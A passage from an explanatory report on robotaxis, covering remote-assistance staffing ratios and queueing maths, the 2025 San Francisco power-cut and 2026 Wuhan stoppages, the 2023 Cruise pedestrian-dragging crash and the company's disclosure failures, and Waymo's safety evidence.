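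The figure of 43 cars per agent overstates each agent's load, because some of the 3,000 cars are always parked, charging or under repair. Four million miles a week is about 23,800 an hour. If cars on the road average 15 mph, about 1,600 of them are driving at any moment, or 23 per agent. Since a full-time worker covers only about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, Waymo must employ about 300 agents to keep 70 on duty, or one for every ten cars.

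### Figures from Cruise and China

In 2023 the New York Times reported that Cruise's staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise responded that its cars opened a remote session every four to five miles, that sessions took up 2 to 4% of their time on the road, and that it typically had one agent for every 15 to 20 driverless cars (Gizmodo, *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*). If a car averaged 15 mph, it would cover 4.5 miles in 18 minutes, and a session taking up 3% of that time would last about 32 seconds.

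Vogt added that cars often opened a session before it was certain that they needed help, and that many sessions ended before a person looked at anything. Others took longer because an agent had to guide the car, according to Teslarati's *Cruise CEO explains robotaxi fleet's human remote assistance system*. If the 2 to 4% includes sessions that no agent answered, that figure overstates how much human help the cars received.

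The New York Times' other figure, 1.5 operations workers per car, covers many jobs besides remote agent. For 400 cars, it implies 600 workers. At one agent per 15 to 20 cars, the same fleet would need 20 to 27 agents on duty, or roughly 85 to 110 employees to cover every shift. Remote agents would then have made up less than a fifth of the operations staff.

According to The AV Market Strategist, a newsletter quoted by Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required one remote operator for every three vehicles because they worried about traffic safety and taxi drivers' jobs, but have since relaxed the rule. In early 2025 Pony.ai told investors that it had reached 20 vehicles per operator and was aiming for 30 by the end of the year.

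| Company or rule | Vehicles per agent | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Chinese rule | 3 | Vehicles on the road |
| Cruise, 2023 | 15–20 | Driverless cars |
| Pony.ai, early 2025 | 20 | Vehicles per remote operator |
| Waymo, February 2026 | 43 | The whole fleet |
| Waymo, February 2026 | about 23 | Cars driving at any moment, estimated at 15 mph |

Waymo's lead over its Chinese competitors may be much smaller than the newsletter suggests. If Pony.ai counts only cars in service, the comparable figure for Waymo is about 23 cars per remote agent.

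### Why a larger fleet needs fewer agents per car

A remote support centre works like a call centre. Its load, the average number of busy agents, is the number of cars multiplied by the share of time each car needs help. With 20 cars that each need help 3% of the time, the load is 0.6. One agent would be enough if requests never overlapped, but some do, so the centre needs spare agents.

Call centres estimate how many with the Erlang C formula. For an average load *A* and *N* agents, the chance that a request has to wait is:

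chance of waiting = *W* / (1 + *A* + *A*²/2! + … + *A*ᴺ⁻¹/(*N* − 1)! + *W*)

where *W* = (*A*ᴺ/*N*!) × *N*/(*N* − *A*)

For 20 cars and three agents, *W* is 0.6³/6 × 3/2.4, or 0.045. The other terms add to 1.78, so the chance that a request has to wait is 0.045/1.825, or 2.5%. With two agents it would be 14%. The formula assumes that requests arrive independently and that any agent can answer any request.

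The table gives the smallest number of agents that keeps the chance of waiting below 3%, if every car needs help 3% of the time.

| Cars | Average load | Agents | Chance of waiting | Cars per agent | Time agents are busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.6 | 3 | 2.5% | 7 | 20% |
| 100 | 3 | 8 | 1.3% | 13 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 42 | 2.5% | 24 | 71% |
| 3,000 | 90 | 110 | 2.6% | 27 | 82% |

The number of cars per agent rises from 7 to 24 as the fleet grows from 20 to 1,000, even though the software is equally good in every row. In a large fleet, a burst of requests from some cars tends to coincide with a quiet spell for others, so the centre needs less spare capacity per car. Delayed requests are also answered sooner. With 32-second sessions, their average wait falls from 13 seconds in the smallest fleet to less than 3 seconds with 1,000 cars.

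The saving comes from having less spare capacity. Three agents can handle up to five times the average load of 20 cars, while 42 agents can handle only 1.4 times the average load of 1,000 cars. That is enough for ordinary random peaks but not for an event that affects many cars at once.

### Larger claims for remote support

Daw and colleagues model a more demanding system, in which a car asks for help before it reaches a difficult spot. A computer simulates many ways the scene could develop, and agents choose a path for each, so an answer is ready whichever happens. One car's request therefore creates a large batch of tasks for the centre.

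In the model, batches can arrive at irregular or correlated times. Daw and colleagues show that when the batches and the staff grow in proportion, the backlog behaves like water in a reservoir, jumping when a batch arrives and draining as agents finish their tasks. They use this to calculate how often the backlog would exceed the centre's capacity and how many agents would keep that acceptably rare.

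They conclude that with the automated driving of 2020, remote support would already be substantially more efficient than a safety driver in every car, even though each request occupies many agents. But this result is for cars that detect when they need help, and a safety driver can also act when the car fails to detect a problem.

Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, used the Erlang C formula to estimate that if automated cars did all the driving in the United States, they would need 19,072 remote operators working in shifts (*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, 2024). He assumes that about 12 million vehicles are on the road at any moment and that each car needs five minutes of help once every 397 hours.

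That assumption is very optimistic. It implies that each car needs help about 0.02% of the time, while Cruise's cars had a session open 2 to 4% of the time. At 3%, about 350,000 agents would be busy at any moment. The rate of one request per 397 hours is based on how often Waymo's test cars disengaged in California in 2018, but a car can need advice many times without disengaging.

Goodall also points out that if every car on the road in Boston alone needed help at once, the 147,000 cars would outnumber the country's remote operators by almost eight to one.

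### When many cars need help at once

Suppose a storm or power cut makes 300 of the 1,000 cars in the earlier example send a request at the same moment. With 32-second sessions, the 42 agents on duty can answer about 79 requests a minute, so they need almost four minutes to clear the backlog, even if the other 700 cars send no requests.

If the cause persists, the cars soon send new requests. Suppose each of the 300 cars drives for two minutes before needing help again, and agents now take a minute per answer because the scenes are confusing. The agents can release 42 cars a minute, so only 84 of the 300 are moving at any time. The other 216 are standing still, and each stop lasts about five minutes. Stationary cars also block the road, which can make other cars send requests.

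A Chinese-style rule of one agent for every three cars would put 333 agents on duty for the same fleet, enough to answer all 300 requests at once. On an ordinary day, about 300 of those agents would be idle.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. A Waymo car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes it also sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it can safely cross, and waits for the answer.

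According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the CPUC, which licenses passenger services in California, the first traffic signals went dark at about noon, and for several hours the cars had little trouble with them. At about 5 pm, requests to remote agents rose far above their usual level and the agents took longer to answer, so some cars stood still at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day in most areas.

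Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that met the CPUC's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve the car. Waymo says some stops had other causes, including ordinary congestion. The figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis given by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, appears to be the number of stops rather than cars, since one car could stop several times.

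The cars could cross most dark junctions. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, quotes Waymo as saying its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if all 1,593 long stops happened at dark signals, the cars made more than four crossings for each one. The confirmation check, which Waymo had added as a precaution, became the bottleneck.

Koopman called the stoppage an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software, according to Fortune (2025). He is right that Waymo let the cars keep running after its support centre fell behind. But the software made each car wait for an agent, so Waymo needed either enough agents to answer or software that could operate without them.

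The ratio of cars to agents would have looked low that evening. If Waymo had about 70 agents on duty, as it did two months later, there were at most 12 cars per agent in the affected area. The agents also had to help cars in other cities. Even a low ratio would not have guaranteed quick answers when so many cars needed the same check.

A stopped robotaxi can endanger people by delaying emergency crews. Waymo's cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation, SFCTA reports from a city hearing in March 2026. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The surge in requests had slowed the hotline too. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's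 chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the road.

Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. These measures address the cause of the December backlog more cheaply than hiring hundreds of agents, but they are specific to power cuts, and an earthquake or a flood would lead to different requests. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the hearing, wanted Waymo to be able to bring in many more staff in an emergency. The company would not say when it would increase its capacity.

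More agents might not have cleared the streets quickly. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone had to free them in the right order. That is difficult if each agent sees only one car's request at a time.

### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. A traffic police officer said that at least 100 cars were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Other vehicles rear-ended some of the stopped cars, but the police reported no injuries.

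Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, interviewed a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated ring road. The passenger called customer service repeatedly without getting an answer, and his 20-minute journey took almost two hours. He could open the doors but stayed inside because of the traffic. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026), citing the Chinese outlet Red Star News, reports that another passenger reached an employee within seconds by pressing the emergency button, and then got out and walked.

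Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the most likely cause was a break in communication between the cars and Baidu's central systems. 凤凰网 gives the same explanation and adds that the lost connection triggered the cars' minimal risk strategy, which was to stop where they were. By September, Baidu had still not published the cause.

If that explanation is right, more agents would not have helped, because the cars could not reach any of them. In San Francisco the connection worked but the agents had too many requests. Both companies' cars could stop on their own but sometimes needed human help to get out of the way.

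A draft Chinese safety standard, completed in June, addresses this weakness. According to 凤凰网, it requires an ADS to handle the situation itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. China also stopped issuing robotaxi authorisations for several months and resumed in July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026). Apollo Go returned to parts of Wuhan's suburbs in August.

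### What remote agents cost

At an assumed $30 an hour, Waymo's agents cost about 9 cents a mile, or 88 cents a ride. A safety driver costs $2.17 a mile, about 25 times as much. Riders pay for about 56% of the miles, so the agents cost 16 cents per paid mile. The true cost may be lower, because half the agents work in the Philippines, but this estimate leaves out supervisors, offices and software.

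Most of the saving comes well before a company reaches Waymo's ratio. An agent who supports 20 cars costs $1.50 per car per hour, compared with $30 for a worker in each car. Going from 20 cars to 43 saves only another 80 cents. Vogt likewise said in 2023 that Cruise had little to gain financially from reducing remote assistance much further.

Waymo could therefore double its agents for another 9 cents a mile, or about $18 million a year. That would shorten queues on a busy evening, and the sum is small for a company that raised $16 billion in February. Cost is a better reason not to staff for the worst case, because one agent for every three cars on the road would cost 67 cents a mile at 15 mph, nearly a third as much as a safety driver.

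### Less need for help, or less oversight?

The AV Market Strategist argues that the cars must handle the vast majority of situations alone, because there are only 70 agents for 3,000 vehicles. The figures do rule out people secretly driving the fleet, since with about 1,600 cars on the road, 70 agents can attend to at most about 4% of them at once.

But these figures do not show that Waymo's cars need less help than Cruise's did. If each of the 1,600 cars needed help 3% of the time, an average of 48 would need it at once. By the Erlang C formula, Waymo would need about 63 agents to keep a car's chance of waiting below 3%, and it has about 70. Its higher ratio of cars to agents could come entirely from having a larger fleet and from counting parked cars. If sessions were also as frequent as at Cruise, each agent would answer about 75 requests an hour.

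Waymo's cars may well need much less help than that. In its letter to Senator Markey, the company said it expected requests per mile to keep falling and would adjust its staffing to match. But expansion could raise the rate, because the cars keep meeting situations they aren't prepared for as Waymo enters new cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

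Three kinds of unpublished data would help settle the question. The most direct is how much agent time the cars use per thousand miles. If that falls as the number of cars per agent rises, the cars are using less help, but if it stays the same, each agent is doing more work.

Waiting times would show whether the agents can keep up. They would need to be reported for the worst hours, because a monthly average would hide an evening like 20 December. California already collects data on stops of two minutes or longer. Waymo at first refused to say how many of these stops its cars made during the power cut, and it still claims confidentiality for the figures in its quarterly reports.

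The third is how often a car went ahead without help when it should have sent a request. Waymo's remedy for power cuts shows why this matters. Its cars now send fewer requests in a marked blackout area, so each agent can support more of them, even if the cars are no better at judging a dark junction than before. Only a record of the cars' mistakes at such junctions before and after the change could show whether the agents' checks had been preventing any.

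## What happened in the Cruise crash of October 2023?

At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing Fifth Street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, without waiting for a remote agent, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

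The fullest account comes from two investigations that Cruise commissioned and published in a filing (Cruise, 2024). The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed what the car did, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company told officials. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their timelines and draws harsher conclusions. Times in the table are in seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit the woman.

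| Seconds from impact | What happened | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk against the signal | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the Nissan's | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her way and she stops in the Nissan's lane | 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
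| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | It hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | Braking |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It moves off with her underneath | Up to 7.7 mph |
| Within 5 | Remote agents connect to the car | Moving |
| 5.8 | It detects a problem with a wheel and begins to stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

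San Francisco police judged the Nissan's driver, who fled, most at fault. They also cited the woman for a traffic violation.

### Why the car hit her

The car had been tracking the woman for half a minute before she stepped into the road. While she crossed its lane, it sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph because it predicted that she would be out of the way by the time it arrived. Koopman thinks this may have broken California law, which requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or do whatever else is needed to keep her safe. She got out of the way in time, so the violation is debatable. But a slower car would have had more time to stop when the Nissan hit her.

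Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the woman, the Cruise car's automated driving system (ADS) predicted paths for both of them that were consistent with a collision. But it only checked whether either path would cross the Cruise car's. It did not check whether the two might hit each other, or where the woman might end up if they did.

The ADS then lost track of her. It classified her as a pedestrian only intermittently as she tumbled over the Nissan's bonnet and roof, and for the last time 0.3 seconds before impact. It eventually braked because it detected something in the space ahead.

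Exponent calculated that the car would have missed her if it had started braking as she landed, 0.78 seconds before impact. It started half a second later and had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her. Cruise wrote in a blog post that its car "unavoidably struck her", but the collision was unavoidable only because of how Cruise had built the car. Koopman points out that the car did not react especially quickly, although companies often cite fast reactions as a reason to trust automated cars.

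### Why the car moved again

The collision software used the last tracked position of the object to work out which side of the car had been hit. Just before impact, the car's body hid most of the woman from its lidar, the laser sensors it used for tracking. They could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane, and the software wrongly placed her beside the car.

That error determined what the car did next, because Cruise had programmed it to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person, but to pull over into the outermost lane after a less serious collision from the side. The ADS no longer recognised her as a pedestrian, but this made no difference because the collision software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a person.

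The car was already in the outermost lane, so it could have stayed where it was. But its map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place, and the ADS kept looking for somewhere to stop.

It also failed to detect that she was underneath. One of the left-hand cameras showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, and the ADS briefly detected them but didn't identify or track them. As her body resisted the car's movement, a wheel spun. The ADS treated the mismatch between the wheels as a fault in the car and stopped. Without that check, the car could have kept driving for up to 100 feet or a full block while looking for a place to stop.

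*In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup* (Mathews, 2024) cites a former employee who said that the cars could not detect objects too close to the ground, and that staff had joked that a car might run over the mayor's cat. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that the weakness was not a complete surprise.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Apart from the map, the car worked as Cruise had designed it, but the design could not handle a person under the car.

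### What could a person have changed?

A human driver could have avoided hitting her, but probably would not have. Exponent concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too. It allowed two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake, and only 2.9 seconds separated the two collisions. Adding the reaction and braking times underestimates the driver's chances, because a braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover in the same time without braking. By the formula used earlier, a driver had about 2.3 seconds to react, so the quicker drivers in Exponent's range would have stopped in time.

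However, drivers would have had to start braking while the woman was still in the next lane, because waiting for her to land would have left them no time. Exponent thinks some drivers would have reacted to the first collision, while others might have missed it because of glare or the pillar beside the windscreen.

Koopman argues that a safety driver could have stopped the car earlier still, as the danger developed. A careful driver might have slowed down when the pedestrian stopped in the middle of traffic. But a driver who trusted the automation might have waited for it to react, as some of the test-track drivers described earlier seem to have done.

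A safety driver would have had a much better chance of preventing the drag. The car stood still for only a twentieth of a second, but the driver would have felt the impact 1.83 seconds before the car moved again. A driver who was ready to take over and needed about a second to react would already have been braking by then, while one who needed 2.25 seconds, the average in urgent takeover experiments, would have braked just after the car restarted.

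Exponent, which Cruise had hired, concedes that an "alert and attentive" driver would have noticed an impact and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation". This is strong evidence because the concession was unfavourable to Cruise, the firm's own client.

The car dragged the pedestrian for about seven seconds. A person on board who missed the first moments could still have ended the dragging sooner, since a car at 7.7 mph stops in less than a metre under hard braking. A safety monitor could have done the same with a control that stopped the car at once.

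The remote agents, who worked in Arizona, connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving again. According to notes that a Cruise employee made more than a week later, one agent saw the woman thrown on to the bonnet and could "see and hear the bumps", and another saw that the car was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either agent. Cruise told the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that its agents gave no input until the car had come to its final stop.

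An agent who understood the scene immediately might have shortened the last few seconds of the drag, if the controls allowed it. But the video was delayed, and few people could have understood the scene in time. Koopman also found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services. A bystander called them two minutes after the crash.

This comparison assumes that the safety driver was paying attention, and the one in Uber's car in Tempe was not. It is also limited because nobody can say how much of the woman's injury in the Cruise crash came from being dragged, since two cars had already hit her at about 20 mph.

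Cruise could also have prevented the dragging without a driver in the car. Koopman suggests that a car should wait briefly for a remote agent after a collision, which in this case would have taken seconds. He suspects that criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the road quickly. The company's later software update would have kept this car stopped. But Cruise wrote that update only after the crash exposed the problem, and a safety driver would not have needed it to keep the car stopped.

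Koopman concludes that Cruise probably removed its safety drivers too early. One crash isn't enough to settle that, because it has to be weighed against all the miles driven without a crash. Cruise counted this as its first pedestrian injury in over five million miles. At the $2.17 a mile calculated earlier, safety drivers would have cost about $11 million over that distance. Cruise settled with the woman for between $8 million and $12 million, according to Mathews. So preventing this one injury might have paid for the drivers, even without counting the company's later losses.

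### What Cruise knew by the next morning

A contractor who went to the scene that night saw blood and skin on the road two to three car lengths behind the car. He took over 100 photographs and videos, which were in Cruise's incident database by 2:23 am. At 3:45 am Matt Wood, the company's director of systems integrity, posted in an internal chat channel that the car had moved after the impact, and confirmed to a colleague that he believed the woman was underneath at the time. More than 100 people attended a 6 am meeting that covered this, and the senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45.

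By then Cruise was telling reporters that its car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". The staff who wrote this did not yet know that the car had dragged the pedestrian. They were trying to correct early news reports, which had blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan.

Once the leaders knew about the drag, they decided not to change the statement. Staff kept giving it to reporters into the afternoon, along with a video that ended at the moment of impact. Aaron McLear, the vice-president of communications, wrote that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press". The public first learned of the drag on 6 October, when Forbes reported what a city politician had said about it.

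The safety and engineering teams asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided against it because of the cars' overall safety record. Vogt called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event.

### What Cruise showed regulators

On 3 October Cruise briefed the mayor's office, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the DMV and a group of city agencies. Its staff planned to play a 45-second video that showed the car dragging the pedestrian, then wait for questions. They did not bring up the dragging themselves in any of the four meetings.

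Wood played the video from his home computer over a poor internet connection. In the NHTSA meeting it kept freezing, and at least two people recalled that he paused it after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. While preparing for that meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel had called the car's second movement the "biggest issue". Someone at the meeting remarked that the last thing anyone would want was to move the car with a pedestrian underneath, and nobody from Cruise said that the car had done so. The company sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon.

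The video played properly only for the city's transport agency, police and fire department. Their officials noticed that the car moved again and asked to see the video several times, and Cruise clearly answered that the woman was underneath. Regulators could therefore have learned about the drag from the video if it had played properly for them.

Cruise and the DMV disagree about whether Cruise showed the full video in their meeting. The California DMV (2023) wrote in its suspension order that the video ended when the car first stopped, and that the DMV learned about the second movement from another agency. Most of the Cruise staff who attended said that Wood played the full video, though the connection was poor, but one agreed with the DMV. A search of Wood's computer did not settle the matter. Two Cruise employees later said that people at the company were relieved that the DMV had not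 noticed the drag, and one recalled a colleague saying "we dodged a bullet".

Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA omitted the drag, and a bad connection could not explain the omission. The agency requires a description of what happened before, during and after a crash. A paralegal who did not know about the drag wrote the first report, and a senior lawyer and the communications director were responsible for approving it. The second report, a week later, said that there was nothing new to add. Cruise included the drag only in its third report, on 3 November, after General Motors (GM), its parent company, had urged it to give a full account.

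### How far to trust the company's investigation

Quinn Emanuel blamed "poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, lack of coordination" and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. But it found that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead regulators. The firm thought it implausible that Cruise would hide from the DMV a video that it sent to NHTSA the same day.

That argument is reasonable for the meetings, but it does not explain the written reports. It also does not apply to the press, to whom Cruise repeated a statement that its leaders knew was wrong. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith concludes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Cruise misled the public and that at some point this became intentional.

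The investigation also had limits. Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but it did not interview the regulators who said that Cruise had misled them. Several workers from the scene and the remote assistance centre declined to talk or did not reply, some of them after Cruise had laid them off. Investigators could not tell from the database who had looked at the contractor's photographs. Quinn Emanuel worked for both GM and Cruise, and Smith notes that it wrote little about GM's role. He also criticises the heavy redactions in Exponent's analysis, which hide even the number of cameras on the car.

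In November 2024 Cruise admitted to more than its lawyers, Quinn Emanuel, had found. Prosecutors had charged it with giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence the investigation", according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. That admission is stronger evidence about the written reports than Quinn Emanuel's finding.

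### The suspension of 24 October

NHTSA opened an investigation on 16 October into this crash and three other incidents involving pedestrians. Eight days later the DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits, one for testing and one for carrying the public. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives four legal grounds:

- the vehicles were not safe for the public's operation
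- Cruise had misrepresented information about the safety of its technology
- an act or omission by the company made its testing an unreasonable risk to the public
- public safety required an immediate suspension

In its order on the testing permit, the California DMV explained how two of these applied. It said that pulling over with the woman underneath had "increased the risk of, and may have caused" further injury, and suggested that other Cruise cars might also be unable to respond safely. It also said that Cruise's omission on 3 October, when the company did not mention this movement, had made it harder for the agency to judge the cars' safety in time.

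Vogt phoned the DMV's director that morning to try to stop the suspension. He said that Cruise had shown the full video, and asked whether the agency really wanted to suspend a permit over a crash that a human driver had started. According to a colleague on the call, he also accepted that Cruise should have paid more attention to the second movement. His question was fair about the first impact, but the DMV's order concerned what the car and the company did afterwards.

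The suspension did not affect Cruise's permit to test with safety drivers, so the company could have put them back behind the wheel in California the next day.

### Recall, penalties and layoffs

Cruise instead paused its driverless cars everywhere, and later its supervised and manually driven cars as well. In early November it recalled 950 vehicles to change how they responded to a collision. Vogt resigned that month. In December nine more people, including senior managers, left because of the company's response to the crash, and Cruise laid off around 900 people, 24% of its staff.

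The penalties for withholding information were small:

- Cruise proposed to pay $112,500 to settle with the California Public Utilities Commission, which had accused it of leaving out important facts, as Mathews reports.
- NHTSA fined it $1.5 million in September 2024 for incomplete crash reports, according to The Verge's *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024).
- Cruise agreed in November 2024 to pay $500,000 to resolve the criminal charge.

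Cruise settled the criminal case through a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors normally drop a charge if the company keeps to certain terms. The agreement was to last three years (Claims Journal, 2024). Cruise had to cooperate with further investigations and send prosecutors annual reports, and officials credited it for promptly investigating itself (Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*).

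Together the three sums come to $2.1 million, or about eight hours of GM's earlier spending on Cruise.

In May 2024 Cruise announced that it would resume testing automated cars in Phoenix, with safety drivers. It planned to map each city again, then offer paid rides with a person supervising, and only then remove the driver. Cruise had followed the same process in San Francisco, but this time it planned to move more slowly. Its new chief safety officer, Steve Kenner, could veto any step.

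In December 2024, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business, saying that expansion would take too much time and money in an increasingly competitive market.

### Why the business closed

The crash alone would probably have forced Cruise to change its software and perhaps to run fewer cars for a while, as it had after the fire-engine collision that August. The pedestrian crash was much worse, and the DMV might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had been fully open about it. But Cruise had described a software fix by early November, and a technical problem with a known fix would not normally keep a company's cars off the road for long.

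Concealing the drag made it much harder for Cruise to get its permits back. The DMV would not consider restoring them until Cruise had explained, among other things, why it had not shared complete data at the start. Cruise did not submit its answers until April 2024, five months after the recall, and the DMV was still reviewing them in May. Koopman argues that the failure to disclose the drag, more than the crash itself, was the main reason Cruise had to shut down its operations. The sequence of events supports him, although half of the DMV's grounds for suspending the permits were about the safety of the cars.

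The cost of the business explains why GM did not simply wait. One person who worked at Cruise told Mathews that the company was aiming for $150 million in annual revenue by the end of 2023, about 27 times what its fares were bringing in that summer, by the earlier estimate. The suspension ended any hope of growing that fast. GM had already put more than $10 billion into Cruise, and it cut Cruise's annual budget by $1 billion. Based on the previous rate of spending, Cruise would still cost over $1.3 billion a year, with hardly any income.

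GM kept funding Cruise for 14 months after the crash, so neither the crash nor the scandal was enough by itself to make it stop. But GM's stated reasons for stopping are hard to separate from the crash and the scandal. Cruise needed more time and money partly because it had lost its permits and most of its managers, and Waymo kept expanding while Cruise's cars were off the road.

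## Are robotaxis without drivers safer than human drivers?

Waymo's driverless cars injure people much less often than human drivers do on similar streets, and outside researchers have confirmed that they crash less. There is less evidence on deaths, and no other company has published enough data for a fair comparison. Waymo had almost none of this evidence when it first removed its safety drivers.

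### What a company can prove before it removes the driver

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far a fleet must drive to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. In 2013 American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet is exactly that deadly, the chance *F* of a death in any one mile is 0.0000000109, and the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, *n* must be large enough to bring that chance down to 5%:

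*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*) = 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. By the same method, the fleet would need about 435 million miles if one person died along the way, and about 580 million if two did. Measuring its death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

At $2.17 a mile, safety drivers for 275 million miles would cost about $600 million, roughly what GM spent on Cruise every three months. Time was the bigger obstacle, because Waymo drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix in 2019 and would have needed 45 years at that rate. Even then, the test would have measured the safety of a car with a safety driver on board, who might have prevented some of the deaths.

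The calculation also assumes that the ADS and the way the company uses it stay the same throughout, as the safety engineer Lorenzo Strigini points out in a discussion quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. But a company that updates its software every few weeks never drives 275 million miles with one version.

Injuries are easier to test than deaths because they are more common. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about four million miles without one to show that its rate is no higher. Waymo had driven only 65,000 miles without a safety driver when it opened its service to the public in 2020, so it could not have passed that test either.

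No company could prove from test driving alone that its cars were safe enough before it removed the driver. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) gives a reason to deploy them anyway, which is that cars on the road may improve faster and so save more lives overall. It also warns that early crashes could turn the public against the technology and stop the industry. The argument for early deployment is reasonable for society as a whole, but the people who share the road with the early cars bear the risk.

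### What Waymo used instead

Waymo relies on a structured argument called a safety case, which California now also requires. According to Waymo's Safety Impact page, engineers list the possible hazards, set a standard for each and test every new version of the software and hardware against those standards. A separate review considers whether the process is adequate. The aim is an "absence of unreasonable risk", which Waymo defines for itself. According to *Waymo Safety Methodology*, an outside summary of its publications, Waymo set out this approach in a 2023 white paper. It had published its wider safety framework in 2020, but the white paper came more than five years after its first tests with an empty driver's seat.

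Much of the evidence comes from simulation. Waymo reconstructed a decade of real fatal crashes in Arizona, as Hawkins describes in *Waymo simulated real-world crashes to prove its self-driving cars can prevent deaths*, and it also replayed its safety drivers' takeovers. In the reconstructions, engineers replaced each human driver in turn with the automated driving system. Waymo reports that the system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

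The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because many of those drivers must have been speeding, drunk or distracted, and the ADS is none of these. The second result is more informative. But the method tests the ADS only on crashes that human drivers had, so it can't reveal a new kind of crash, such as a car that stops and then drags a pedestrian.

In collision-avoidance tests, Waymo compares its automated driving system with a model of a sober driver who is already looking at the hazard, which is a higher standard than the average human driver. The tests can include situations that are too dangerous or too rare to wait for on public roads, but only if the engineers think of them.

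The last element is staged release. At the human rate, the chance of a death in 65,000 miles is 0.07%. Even for a fleet ten times as deadly, it would be 0.7%, so starting with a few cars puts few people at risk. But so few miles also provide very little evidence of whether the cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo (2023) reported two crashes serious enough to report to the police in its first million driverless miles. Human drivers in its service areas average about four in that distance, but they would have two or fewer nearly a quarter of the time by chance alone.

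### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares its crashes with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance. The counts are derived from figures on Waymo's Safety Impact page. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals for those counts and treat the human crash rate as known.

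| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
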